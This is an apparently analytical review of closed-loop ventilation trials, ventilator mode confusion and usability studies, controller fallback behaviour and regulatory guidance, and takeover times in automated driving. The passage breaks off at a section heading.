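The clinician enters the patient's height and sex, chooses target ranges for carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation, and sets limits on airway pressure and PEEP. Presets supply starting values for different conditions. In the largest trial, the preset for normal lungs had a saturation target of 92 to 96%. The preset for brain injury had a target of 95 to 99% and held carbon dioxide close to 35 mmHg, because carbon dioxide affects blood flow to the brain. It left PEEP under manual control.

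Staff can switch the controllers for minute volume, PEEP and oxygen on or off separately, which allows eight combinations. A clinician who wants a particular tidal volume or breathing rate cannot enter it, a limit described for the older mode in StatPearls' *Adaptive Support Ventilation* (2023). The clinician can only change the targets and see how the algorithm responds, or leave the mode.

Staff also have to recognize when a loop is working from a bad measurement. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* (Bernardi, Bettex and colleagues, 2024), the protocol for a trial after heart surgery, requires staff to switch off the oxygen and PEEP controllers if saturation in a blood sample is more than 5% lower than the skin sensor's reading. If carbon dioxide in the blood differs from the exhaled value by 5 mmHg or more, they shift the target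 instead. The ventilator cannot make either check because it has no access to the blood sample.

### SmartCare and proportional assist ventilation

Other closed-loop modes automate less. SmartCare, from the German company Dräger, automates only weaning, the gradual withdrawal of support. It adjusts the pressure that assists the patient's own breaths, lowers it in steps as long as breathing stays comfortable, and then tests whether the patient can manage with minimal help. The clinician still sets PEEP and oxygen.

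Proportional assist ventilation helps in proportion to the patient's effort and has no target for tidal volume. This is shared control in the narrow sense, but the ventilator shares control with the patient rather than with the clinician.

The large PROMIZING trial compared one version, PAV+, with ordinary pressure support, which gives every breath the same boost. *Beyond equipoise* (Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the trial as finding no difference in the time until patients could successfully come off the ventilator.

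### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues, 2026) reports ACTiVE, the largest trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV. Between October 2020 and June 2025, seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomized 1,514 adults to automated or conventional ventilation. All had been on a ventilator for less than an hour and were likely to need it for at least a day.

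The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days out of 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died counted as having zero ventilator-free days, so shorter ventilation in those patients did not count in a treatment's favor.

| Outcome | Automated | Conventional | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 602 | 599 | |
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |
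| Days on ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 days longer (0.0 to 1.4) |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% | Hazard ratio 1.04 (0.86 to 1.25) |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% | Not significant after adjustment |
| Needed rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% | Not significant after adjustment |

Automated ventilation did not increase ventilator-free days. The median was slightly higher with automated ventilation, but the odds ratio was below 1, which presumably means slightly lower odds of a good result. The two measures can differ because a median describes only the patient in the middle. Patients on conventional care also died less often, and the survivors among them spent less time on a ventilator, though chance could explain either difference.

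The figures for rescue treatment and severe lack of oxygen tend in the opposite direction. Most of the difference in rescue treatment came from turning fewer patients onto their stomachs, and the staff who made that decision knew which kind of ventilation each patient was getting. The last two rows are adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, because a trial that tests many outcomes will probably find some differences by chance.

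About a fifth of the randomized patients are missing from the analysis. A person just put on a ventilator usually cannot consent to a trial, so the hospitals randomized patients first and sought written consent from them or their representatives within 72 hours. They did not obtain it for 150 of the 752 patients in the automated group and 163 of the 762 in the conventional group. The losses were similar in the two groups, which makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because by the time people decided whether to consent, treatment was under way and the patient might already have improved or died.

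The comparison group got unusually good care. Staff followed a protocol that limited tidal volume to 6 to 8 mL per kilogram, capped airway pressure and used as little oxygen as possible. They checked at least three times a day whether patients were ready to breathe with less support. Patients were already receiving about 6.5 mL per kilogram when they entered the trial, so the algorithm had little to correct. In both groups, clinicians decided when to remove the breathing tube, so a ventilator that got a patient ready overnight could save no time if nobody acted until the ward round.

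Many patients also had less to gain because their lungs were not the main problem. About half needed a breathing tube because of cardiac arrest or a neurological condition, and how soon such patients wake may matter more than fine adjustments to the ventilator.

The clearest advantage of automated ventilation was in ventilation quality, which depends on how well measurements such as tidal volume, pressure, carbon dioxide and saturation stay within set limits. The odds of being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high with automated ventilation, and the share in the worst zone was 26.9%, compared with 45.0% without it. But only about 13% of patients, roughly 156 people, had enough data for this comparison. The 95% interval of 1.43 to 1.57 is narrow for so few people, presumably because each contributed many measurements, and it doesn't account for possible differences between these patients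 and the other 87%. The measure also favors the machine, as time in range does for BIS.

### Why "no difference" does not mean "equivalent"

ACTiVE doesn't establish that automated systems achieved outcomes "equivalent to conventional management", although Schultz and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the trial, write that they did. To show equivalence, researchers have to set an acceptable difference in advance, as Matsuki and colleagues did for their fluid controller, and the whole confidence interval has to fall within it in both directions. ACTiVE's designers instead set out to show that automation was better, although PubMed indexes it as an equivalence trial.

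At the worse end of either interval, few doctors would call automated and conventional ventilation equivalent. If 36.5% of patients die under conventional care, a hazard ratio between 0.86 and 1.25 corresponds to a death rate of roughly 32% to 43% under automated ventilation. Survivors might spend anywhere from no extra time to almost a day and a half more on the ventilator.

The trial was probably also less sensitive than planned. It was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days, assuming an average of 20 days and a standard deviation of 9. But more than a third of the patients died and were counted as having zero days, while a quarter had over 26. That spread implies a standard deviation closer to 11 or 12, which would lower the chance of detecting a 1.5-day difference to about 60% in a simple comparison of averages.

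ACTiVE still gives useful evidence about delegating control. Experienced teams handed the breath-by-breath adjustments to an algorithm for days at a time, and their patients did about as well as those whose ventilators were adjusted by hand under a strict protocol. Large harm is therefore unlikely under those conditions. The Bottom Line concludes that the trial "establishes safety", which is too strong given the range of death rates above. Even in the automated group, the median patient spent 96% of the time in the assigned mode and the rest, about an hour a day, in some other mode.

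The result might be quite different in an ordinary hospital. Where staff have too little time to follow a protocol, the algorithm would replace worse care and could do more good, but there would also be fewer people to notice that a saturation sensor was reading too high. ACTiVE cannot show which effect would be larger, because its hospitals were not short of expertise or motivation.

### What the smaller trials add

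Earlier trials had made closed-loop ventilation look more promising. A previous meta-analysis found that it shortened patients' time on a ventilator, but NEJM Clinician points out that most of the trials were small or took place in units with variable practices. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* (Goossen, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 randomized trials of six closed-loop systems. Only five involved more than one hospital, and the researchers could not hide the type of ventilation from the staff in any of the 51.

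INTELLiVENT-ASV, the more advanced mode, had a less impressive record than plain ASV. In the review's summary table, eight trials of plain ASV found better patient outcomes and six found no difference. For SmartCare, six trials found better outcomes, two found no difference and one found worse. All eight trials of INTELLiVENT-ASV found no difference. This count doesn't account for the size and quality of each trial, and the modes were tested on different patients and compared with different kinds of manual care. Even so, ACTiVE's main result should not have been very surprising.

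One way automation might protect the lungs is by reducing mechanical power, the energy that the ventilator transfers to the lungs each minute. Buiteman-Kruizinga, Serpa Neto and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, estimated it from the breathing rate (RR), the tidal volume in liters and the two pressures that the ventilator applies:

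$$\text{power (J/min)} = 0.098 \times RR \times V_T \times (P_{insp} + PEEP)$$

A ventilator giving 16 half-liter breaths a minute, with an inspiratory pressure of 13 cmH2O above a PEEP of 8 cmH2O, delivers mechanical power of about 16.5 joules a minute. In the INTELLiPOWER trial, 96 patients each received three hours of INTELLiVENT-ASV and three hours of conventional ventilation, in random order. Median power was 15.8 joules a minute with automation and 16.1 without it. It fell clearly only in patients who were making no effort to breathe, from 19.0 to 16.9 joules a minute.

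In *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, Serafini, Geerts and colleagues (2026) later measured power directly from the pressure and volume curves of 38 of these passive patients. The median was 15.0 joules a minute with automation and 18.6 without. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain the finding, but this is not independent confirmation because the patients came from the same trial.

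Non-randomized evidence had suggested a much larger effect. *Effect of INTELLiVENT-ASV versus Conventional Ventilation on Ventilation Intensity*, an observational study of COVID-19 patients, found that power fell by 7.3 joules a minute after a switch to automation. The average difference in INTELLiPOWER was 0.44 joules a minute. COVID-19 patients may have had more to gain, and some may have been improving anyway when staff changed the mode.

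INTELLiPOWER may also have underestimated the difference. About two thirds of its patients were already on automated ventilation before the trial began, and roughly half had the automated period first. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients* cites earlier evidence that staff who switch from automated to conventional ventilation tend to copy the machine's settings. Settings in the conventional period would then partly reflect the algorithm. Because of this habit, a clinician who takes back control may also keep following the automated settings for a while.

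For oxygen alone, the evidence of better control is stronger. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (Mól, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies with 1,577 participants, some of them on masks or nasal tubes instead of ventilators. Automatic control increased the time saturation spent in its target range by about 25 percentage points. Time with too little oxygen fell by only about 1 point, and the evidence for that was low-certainty. Much of the gain therefore probably came from avoiding too much oxygen, which is also harmful but rarely an emergency.

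*Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of INTELLiPOWER, found no such gain. It scored 356,598 breaths from 53 patients and counted a breath as optimal if saturation was good and the combination of PEEP and oxygen fraction was suitable. On average, 45.9% of breaths were optimal in each mode. The patients were stable and each period lasted only about three hours, so there were few changes for a fast controller to correct.

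### Does automation save work?

If patients do about as well either way, the best argument for automation may be that it frees staff. Schultz and colleagues make this case and call ACTiVE and PROMIZING missed opportunities because neither trial measured workload. They want future trials to treat the burden on caregivers as a main outcome. They also accept that automation could reduce work, increase it or merely change the kind of work staff do.

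Most of the data are counts of manual setting changes or alarms. *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation in postoperative cardiac surgery* (2025) reports such counts for POSITiVE, a trial of 220 heart surgery patients in which INTELLiVENT-ASV had improved ventilation quality. The counts cover the first three hours of ventilation, or less if the breathing tube was removed sooner. The table lists the paper's hourly rates alongside the oxygen-related totals that Botta and colleagues recorded over about three hours per patient.

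| Average count | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| After heart surgery, per hour | | |
| Changes to control ventilation | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Actions to manage alarms | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Critical alarms | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| INTELLiPOWER, oxygen only, per patient | | |
| Manual changes | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Alarms | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Minutes of alarms | 6.6 | 2.2 |

Staff made fewer changes by hand in both studies. For patients recovering from heart surgery, they made about two fewer an hour. If each change took a minute, a nurse would save two minutes an hour per patient, which would help but wouldn't let a unit run with fewer nurses. The nurses liked the closed-loop mode, rating it 8 out of 10 against 7 for conventional ventilation, but found it no easier to use.

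The alarm results conflict. After heart surgery, critical alarms were equally common with automated and conventional ventilation, but in INTELLiPOWER, oxygen alarms were about five times as common with automation. Botta and colleagues say that some of these alarms, such as the one that sounds when the oxygen controller switches off, don't exist in conventional modes. Their staff were experienced with the mode, so poor training is an unlikely cause. Some of the extra alarms are therefore about the automation itself and add to the work of supervising it.

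Meanwhile, the ventilator was making a median of 32 changes to PEEP or oxygen per patient, about one every six minutes. Staff remained responsible for these changes even though they didn't have to make them. Counts of button presses leave out the time a nurse spends looking at the screen, working out why a setting has moved or deciding whether to trust it. Goossen and colleagues found that no trial had studied workload in enough detail to settle the matter.

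The next substantial data should come from POSITiVE II, the trial that Bernardi and colleagues designed. It will randomize 328 heart surgery patients at several hospitals and use ventilator records to count manual changes, alarms and responses to alarms. TrialX's *I-ASV in Cardiac Surgery* lists it as still recruiting. Many of the same researchers worked on POSITiVE II, ACTiVE, INTELLiPOWER and the 2024 review, so a workload study by an unconnected group would be especially valuable.

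## Mode errors and fallback to manual control in operating rooms and intensive care

A nurse or anesthesiologist may use ventilators from several manufacturers in the same week, whereas an airline pilot usually flies one type of aircraft at a time. Clinicians also often take over machines that colleagues set up. Most of the evidence on how clinicians misread these machines comes from ordinary ventilators and anesthesia machines, whose modes follow fixed rules. Few of the studies involve closed-loop control or learned models.

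### One mode, several names

Manufacturers choose their own names for ventilation modes. Minotra, Dain and Burns (2017), in *Protocol for Usability Testing and Validation of the ISO Draft International Standard*, cite a 2010 count of 174 different mode terms on 34 ventilators. One common mode adjusts the pressure from breath to breath so that the patient receives a set volume. Its label is "Volume Control Plus" on the Puritan Bennett 840 and "Pressure Control Ventilation - Volume Guaranteed" on the GE Engstrom. Both names are defensible, but someone who has learned only one of them may not recognize the other.

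The opposite problem, one name for different behaviors, is probably more dangerous because nothing looks unfamiliar. Minotra and colleagues note that "CMV", for continuous mandatory ventilation, means different things on different ventilators. Even a mode with a standard name can behave in a nonstandard way. Murias, Montanyà and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic detection of ventilatory modes during invasive mechanical ventilation*, describe Maquet ventilators that let in extra gas during volume-controlled ventilation if the patient tries to inhale faster than the set flow allows. This is more comfortable for the patient, but the breath can then exceed the volume the clinician chose to protect the lungs.

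Watching the patient's breaths doesn't always reveal the mode either. Murias and colleagues wrote software to identify it from the pressure and flow curves, because most ventilators don't transmit the mode through their data ports. The software's results matched bedside records in 433 of 486 cases (89%). In 20 cases it identified the wrong mode, mostly when the breathing pattern was very regular. If a patient makes no effort and the lungs don't change, a mode that fixes the volume and a mode that fixes the pressure can produce nearly identical breaths. Once the lungs stiffen, the fixed-volume mode delivers the same volume at a higher pressure, while the fixed-pressure mode delivers smaller breaths. Much like the Asiana crew with HOLD, a clinician who has misread the mode may get no sign of it until then.

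Minotra and colleagues also cite the case of a respiratory therapist from a cardiothoracic unit who went to help a 28-year-old patient in a neurological intensive care unit. The therapist changed the ventilator settings to raise the patient's oxygen level, and the change caused barotrauma, an injury from excess pressure. The therapist later said that the ventilator was unfamiliar and different from the one in the cardiothoracic unit. Minotra and colleagues use the case to argue for standard names, but it is better evidence that unfamiliar ventilators are dangerous in general, since the therapist could have misjudged a setting whose name was clear.

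### The same action, different effects

Controls can mislead in the same way as names. A clinician who is used to one anesthesia machine may try to silence an alarm on another and start its power-off sequence instead. Strictly, this is a confusion between two machines rather than two modes of one machine, but in both cases a practiced action has a different effect from the one the clinician learned.

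Requiring several steps to switch off a machine gives a clinician who is doing so by mistake a chance to notice, but the steps have to be clear. During shutdown of the Monnal T60 transport ventilator, a message tells the user to "press the button". Schmutz, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the usability of transport ventilators*, found that most users thought this meant the power button, but it meant the rotary knob.

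On the Monnal T60 and Hamilton-T1 ventilators, users can cap peak airway pressure only by changing the upper limit of the pressure alarm. A nurse who raises that limit to stop a nuisance alarm therefore also raises the pressure the ventilator may apply. On a ventilator with a separate pressure control, the same action would affect only the alarm.

A mode can also carry over from one patient to the next. *Turn Your Alarms On*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes a patient whose breathing circuit disconnected under the surgical drapes. The anesthesia machine's alarms were flashing, but someone had apparently silenced them, and the patient suffered severe permanent brain damage. Staff often silence alarms at the end of an operation because disconnecting the patient for transport would set them off for no reason. On many monitors, the alarms then stayed silent until someone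 reactivated them, so an anesthesiologist could make a mode error with the next patient by leaving them off and assuming that silence meant the patient was safe.

Moving equipment between departments creates another risk of mode error. Anesthesia machines have a manual/spontaneous mode, in which a patient who stops breathing gets no breaths unless someone squeezes a bag. Most intensive care ventilators have no such mode, so an intensive care nurse using a borrowed anesthesia machine may not expect it.

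### Usability tests of ventilators

Schmutz and colleagues asked 34 anesthesia residents at a German university hospital to carry out 20 tasks on each of four transport ventilators, which staff use to keep patients breathing while moving them. The tasks included switching the device on, setting the volume of each breath, changing modes and reading the battery level. The residents sat in a quiet room with the ventilators connected to an artificial lung where necessary. The investigators counted a task as failed if a resident needed help more than three times or took longer than four minutes.

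| Ventilator | Tasks failed | Times residents needed help | Average time for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monnal T60 | 10.9% | 55 | 368 seconds |
| Hamilton-T1 | 8.6% | 44 | 294 seconds |
| Oxylog 3000 plus | 4.2% | 12 | 214 seconds |
| Medumat Transport | 3.0% | 6 | 204 seconds |

The help and time figures exclude failed tasks, so they understate how difficult the hardest tasks were. Familiarity doesn't explain the ranking, because only one resident had ever used the Medumat, which did best, while 24 had at least some experience with the Oxylog.

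On the Monnal T60, 42% of the failures came from activating pressure support, the mode that boosts a patient's own breaths. The paper's discussion section gives 42% as a share of all errors, but its results tie the figure to this one device. With 34 residents and 20 tasks, a failure rate of 10.9% is about 74 failures, and 42% of those is about 31, so by these figures nearly every resident failed the pressure support task. On the Hamilton-T1, 52% of the failures came from connecting the breathing hoses, which does not involve modes.

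The Monnal T60 was the only one of the four to use the standard name for this mode, PSV, but most residents chose CPAP instead. On the Oxylog and the Medumat, pressure support is part of modes labeled "Spont-CPAP" and "CPAP + ASB", and Schmutz and colleagues suggest that experience with the other devices misled some residents. If so, a standard name may help little, or even cause errors, while other machines in the hospital use different names. The test can't isolate the effect of the name, though, because residents also struggled with other parts of the Monnal's interface. Many couldn't find the power button, which is on the side, and some ejected the battery while looking for it.

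More experienced users also make mistakes. In *The usability of ventilators*, Morita, Weinstein and colleagues (2016) tested four intensive care ventilators with 48 respiratory therapists in North Carolina, about 63% of whom had at least five years of experience. The therapists had 90 minutes to explore the machines, then worked through seven simulated scenarios with 16 tasks on each ventilator, including changing modes and changing back. Two observers recorded use errors and close calls, in which the therapist recovered from an error before it compromised the task.

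| Ventilator | Tasks with an error or close call |
|---|---|
| Maquet SERVO-U | 9.1% |
| Hamilton G5 | 12.8% |
| Puritan Bennett 980 | 13.2% |
| Dräger V500 | 16.9% |

The average therapist had trouble with about 1.5 tasks on the best machine and 2.7 on the worst. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the SERVO-U's advantages over the G5 and the V500 were statistically significant. Maquet makes the SERVO-U, which performed best, and Maquet's parent group paid for the study. The lead investigator analyzed the data without knowing which ventilator each result came from. This protects against bias in the analysis but less against bias in the choice of tasks.

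The two sets of percentages aren't comparable. Morita's figures include therapists who made an error and corrected it, while a resident who corrected an error in time would not count as having failed. Neither set is a rate of mode errors. Both studies show that a machine's design changes how often trained people make errors or fail at the same tasks, which makes it hard to blame the clinician alone.

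### What nurses looked at during closed-loop ventilation

*Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (Buehler, Herling and colleagues, 2021) came closest to observing how clinicians supervise closed-loop ventilation in real care. At the University Hospital Zurich, 28 intensive care nurses wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour while looking after a patient on INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop mode. Twelve had used the mode for less than a year. The researchers didn't tell the nurses what the study was about or how to use the ventilator.

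The nurses spent a median of 13% of the time looking at the ventilator. They looked mostly at the conventional settings and at numbers such as pressure, breath volume and breathing rate. They paid little attention to the two panels that show how the closed loop is managing oxygen and ventilation. Experienced nurses looked at the oxygen panel longer than inexperienced ones did.

Buehler and colleagues conclude that nurses have not yet adapted their habits to supervising automation and need training to do so. That may be right, but the data allow a less worrying interpretation. The area the researchers classified as "settings" included the ventilation mode and the alarms, so nurses who ignored the closed-loop panels may still have checked which mode was active. The numbers also show how the patient is doing, which is arguably what a nurse should check first. These nurses probably saw less of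 the information they would need if the ventilator stopped, such as why it was changing its settings and how close it was to its limits.

No emergency occurred during the recordings, and the study had no comparison group of nurses using conventional ventilation, so it can't show whether looking at the panels would have helped anyone take over. Less experienced nurses said they were more afraid of making mistakes with the mode, but both groups gave its safety a middling score of about 3 out of 7.

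### What a controller does when its sensor fails

If the electrode that measures BIS comes loose during an operation, the controller has to detect the bad signal before it can enter its fallback mode. Detection is easy if the signal disappears and much harder if the sensor keeps producing plausible numbers. If an oxygen sensor reads 96% when the true saturation is 90%, nothing triggers the fallback mode, and the controller may reduce the oxygen. The 50% signal-quality threshold in Neckebroek's sedation computer was a compromise, since a higher threshold would have caused more interruptions and alarms, and a lower one would have let the computer dose the patient based on noise.

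After the controller detects the fault, it still has to do something with the drug. The table shows the main options for an infusion pump and a false belief that each could encourage.

| Output after the fault | Main risk | What a clinician might wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last dose | The dose may suit a moment that has passed | The pump is still following the patient |
| Change to a preset dose | The preset may be wrong for this patient | The pump changed the dose because the patient changed |
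| Stop | The drug wears off | The pump has stopped because the patient needs no more for now |

Holding the last dose avoids a sudden change, but the last dose may have been unusual. If an incision has just caused the controller to raise propofol from 6 to 9 mg per kilogram an hour, holding the new rate for ten minutes gives a 70 kg patient 35 mg more than the old rate would have. The patient may no longer need the extra propofol once the surgeon stops cutting. A preset dose avoids this problem but discards the controller's adjustments for that patient.

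Whether stopping is safe depends on the treatment. Hureau's controller stops remifentanil when blood pressure or heart rate falls too low, which is sensible because the drug can lower both further. Stopping a drug that supports blood pressure could be dangerous within minutes, and a ventilator can't safely stop if the patient isn't breathing.

When a device changes mode, the clinician needs an explanation as well as an alarm. In FDA's example, a pump loses its sensor and continues at a predetermined dose. FDA recommends that the display then show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient received under automatic control, the history of vital signs, and how to fix the problem. A clinician who has silenced the alarms or learned to ignore them may miss the change.

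The return to automatic control can also go wrong. If a nurse gives 40 mg of propofol by hand while automatic control is off, a controller that estimates the amount of drug in the patient's body from its own pump's records will miss that dose. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. The sedation computer's automatic restart saves work but does not prompt the nurse for this information.

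An anesthesia machine can lose one function and keep another. APSF's *Recurrent Intraoperative Anesthesia Machine Malfunctions* describes two operations in which a loose cable caused the machine's control board to lose contact with its display. A backup oxygen control engaged automatically, but the machine could no longer deliver anesthetic vapor. An error screen displayed instructions to use the backup oxygen control and restart the machine. Both teams switched to intravenous drugs until the machine had restarted, and neither patient was harmed. A team that noticed only that oxygen was still flowing could have let the patient wake up.

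A fallback to manual control is also useless if the clinician can't reach the control. In another APSF report, a power failure left the valves of a Dräger anesthesia ventilator in a state that could prevent the anesthesiologist from ventilating the patient by hand. The machine had a working override button for this situation, with a bright red light in it, but the button was low on the left side, behind other parts, and the anesthesiologist did not immediately see it.

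A more ambitious controller would hand over control before it fails. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a hypothetical autonomous insulin pump that predicts it won't be able to control a patient's blood sugar and alerts a nurse to take over, showing its dosing history and forecast. The nurse would have more time to respond than with an alarm that sounds after control has failed. The pump would have to predict its failures reliably, which may be especially hard for a learned model whose training data contained few patients like the one being treated. The example illustrates the idea for designers and doesn't show that such a pump would work.

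### What the guidance and standards call for

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices identifies mode confusion as a risk and recommends that the display show users the current mode and when the device changes it. It says manufacturers should define the conditions for entering and leaving each mode and show them to the user. The device should also warn users when it is approaching its limits, for instance when a pump has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. Such a pump is still in automatic mode, so a mode label alone would not reveal the problem.

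FDA recommends that nothing in a fallback mode impede the user from taking over treatment, and that designers allow for the user's reaction time and training. If a manufacturer relies on a person to intervene, it should test whether people can. FDA adds that simulations may not be enough, because some errors may appear only in real use. It also recommends that manufacturers check recalls and incident reports for any existing monitor, pump, or other device they build into a closed loop.

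All of this is advice, so manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law. FDA finalized the guidance in September 2023. The agency has since replaced the quality regulation the guidance refers to, effective February 2026, and has added a notice telling manufacturers to consult the new one.

The main international standard for these devices is International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) 60601-1-10. The 2020 edition uses "shall" for requirements that a manufacturer must meet to claim compliance and "should" for recommendations (IEC, 2020). The standard has a separate clause on fallback modes, which FDA recommends that manufacturers follow. Its scope explicitly includes controllers based on neural networks.

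The final draft of IEC's 2020 amendment to the standard requires devices to be able to log the target, the controller's output, the measured quantity and any other patient data that the controller uses, but not the mode. If a log meets only this minimum, an investigator could have to work out from the doses whether the machine or a person was in control. FDA recommends logging more, including mode changes, entries into fallback and the number of times clinicians intervened. The committee planned a second edition of the standard for some time after 2024, which would be a good opportunity to require logging the mode, but the 2020 version is still the most recent one listed for sale.

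ISO 19223, published in 2019, gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for ventilators, but changing familiar terms has its own drawbacks. The draft that Minotra and colleagues examined replaced "PEEP", a term that intensive care staff use every day, with "baseline airway pressure". They proposed an experiment to test whether the vocabulary reduces errors. About 60 respiratory therapists and trainees would use a familiar and an unfamiliar ventilator, with either the manufacturers' terms or the standard ones. They published the plan without results, but the residents' trouble with the Monnal T60 is a reason to run the experiment.

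### How often it happens

These sources don't show how often clinicians misread the mode of a closed-loop device, or how often patients come to harm as a result. The usability tests used conventional modes and no real patients, and incident reports, as in aviation, don't show how many uses went well. Minotra and colleagues cite figures from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, showing that human factors and communication were the most common root causes of the serious ventilator incidents reported to it between 2004 and 2015. Those categories are too broad to count mode errors, and hospitals report only some of their incidents.

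Learned systems have been studied even less. In *The Cognitive Transaction*, Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have studied how well AI models perform in anesthesia and how hospitals introduce them, but have largely neglected the moment when a clinician must decide what to do with a model's output during an operation. Much of the AI they discuss only predicts or advises, so a clinician has to act before anything changes, whereas a learned controller would adjust the drug without the clinician acting first.

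Better logs would provide part of the data needed to estimate how often fallbacks cause mode confusion. If every device recorded its fallbacks, as FDA recommends, hospitals could count them and measure how long each one lasted before someone responded. A slow response would not prove confusion, because the nurse might have understood the situation but been busy with another patient. Researchers would also have to ask clinicians, soon after a sample of these events, what they had thought the machine was doing.

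## How people take back control, and how long it takes

When an infusion pump sounds its fallback alarm, a nurse has to notice it, work out what went wrong, choose a response and carry it out before the patient is harmed. A driver goes through the same steps in a few seconds when an automated car signals them to take over on a highway. Researchers have timed hundreds of groups of drivers doing this, mostly in simulators. The automation in those experiments was generally scripted or rule-based, so the timings don't cover learned controllers.

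### The stages and the time budget

A takeover has five stages. The person notices that something has changed, understands what the machine and the process are doing, decides what to do, acts, and then stabilizes the process, which may take several corrections. The stages can overlap, and people sometimes act before they understand. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence for drivers, who perceive a warning, process it, choose a response, get their hands and feet back on the controls, and steer or brake. The paper measures takeover time only until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, so it leaves out the time spent stabilizing the car.

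The process itself also needs time to respond. Let *T* be the time from the first usable sign of a problem until harm occurs, and *d* the time the process takes to respond to the right action. The takeover succeeds only if

$$t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + t_{stabilize} + d \le T$$

The time budget is *T* − *d*, and the five stages have to fit inside it.

Suppose a car traveling at 120 km/h warns its driver seven seconds before it would hit a stopped truck. If the driver brakes hard, at 8 meters per second squared, the car needs about 69 meters to stop. At full speed it covers that distance in about two seconds, so the driver must be braking hard within five seconds of the warning. Driving researchers usually call the whole seven seconds the time budget, so the driver has less time to respond than the budget suggests. In anesthesia, waiting for a drug to work can use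 up most of the available time. If a patient will start to move in three minutes and extra propofol takes two minutes to work, the anesthesiologist must give it within one minute.

### Why the average is the wrong design figure

In an invented example, people have 6 seconds to take over, and their takeover times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. The average person has two seconds to spare, but the share who take too long is

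$$P(t > 6) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{6-4}{1.5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.33) \approx 0.09$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. About 9% of takeovers come too late. If the designer had allowed only the average time of 4 seconds, half of them would.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that real takeover times are usually right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. The next table compares the normal distribution above with a skewed one (a lognormal) that has the same mean and standard deviation.

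| Late takeovers the designer accepts | Time needed, normal | Time needed, skewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.0 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.6 seconds | 11.5 seconds |

The two distributions require nearly the same amount of time if one takeover in ten may be late, but the skewed one requires almost three more seconds if only one in a thousand may be. An experiment with 30 participants can estimate the mean takeover time fairly well but reveals very little about such rare, slow takeovers. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

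Across 397 experimental conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time. When people are slower on average, their takeover times also tend to vary more, so slower conditions need a larger margin above the average than faster ones.

### What the driving experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers who only had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies to separate the effects of different conditions.

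| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Warning that includes sound instead of visual only | 1.41 seconds faster |

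The last comparison rests on five or fewer studies. The others are statistically significant.

Drivers tend to take longer to respond when they have more time, so these times are not a simple measure of how long drivers need. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds and 2.89 when they had seven. The drivers with seven seconds evidently could have responded sooner. Takeover time therefore depends on motivation as well as ability, and a designer who adds two seconds to the warning may gain only about 1.2 seconds of margin.

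Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from the studies they tabulate, and suggest the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. They also argue that giving drivers too much time to take over makes outcomes worse, partly because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

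The buffer figure is less reliable than it looks. Nine of the tabulated studies compared several time budgets, and in six of those the recommended budget was the longest one tested. Such a study can show that seven seconds is better than four, but not whether ten would be better than seven. A budget that adapts to the driver is sensible, but the car would have to predict when a driver will respond slowly. Predicting the average driver's response would again leave the slowest drivers with too little time.

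### A fast response can be a poor one

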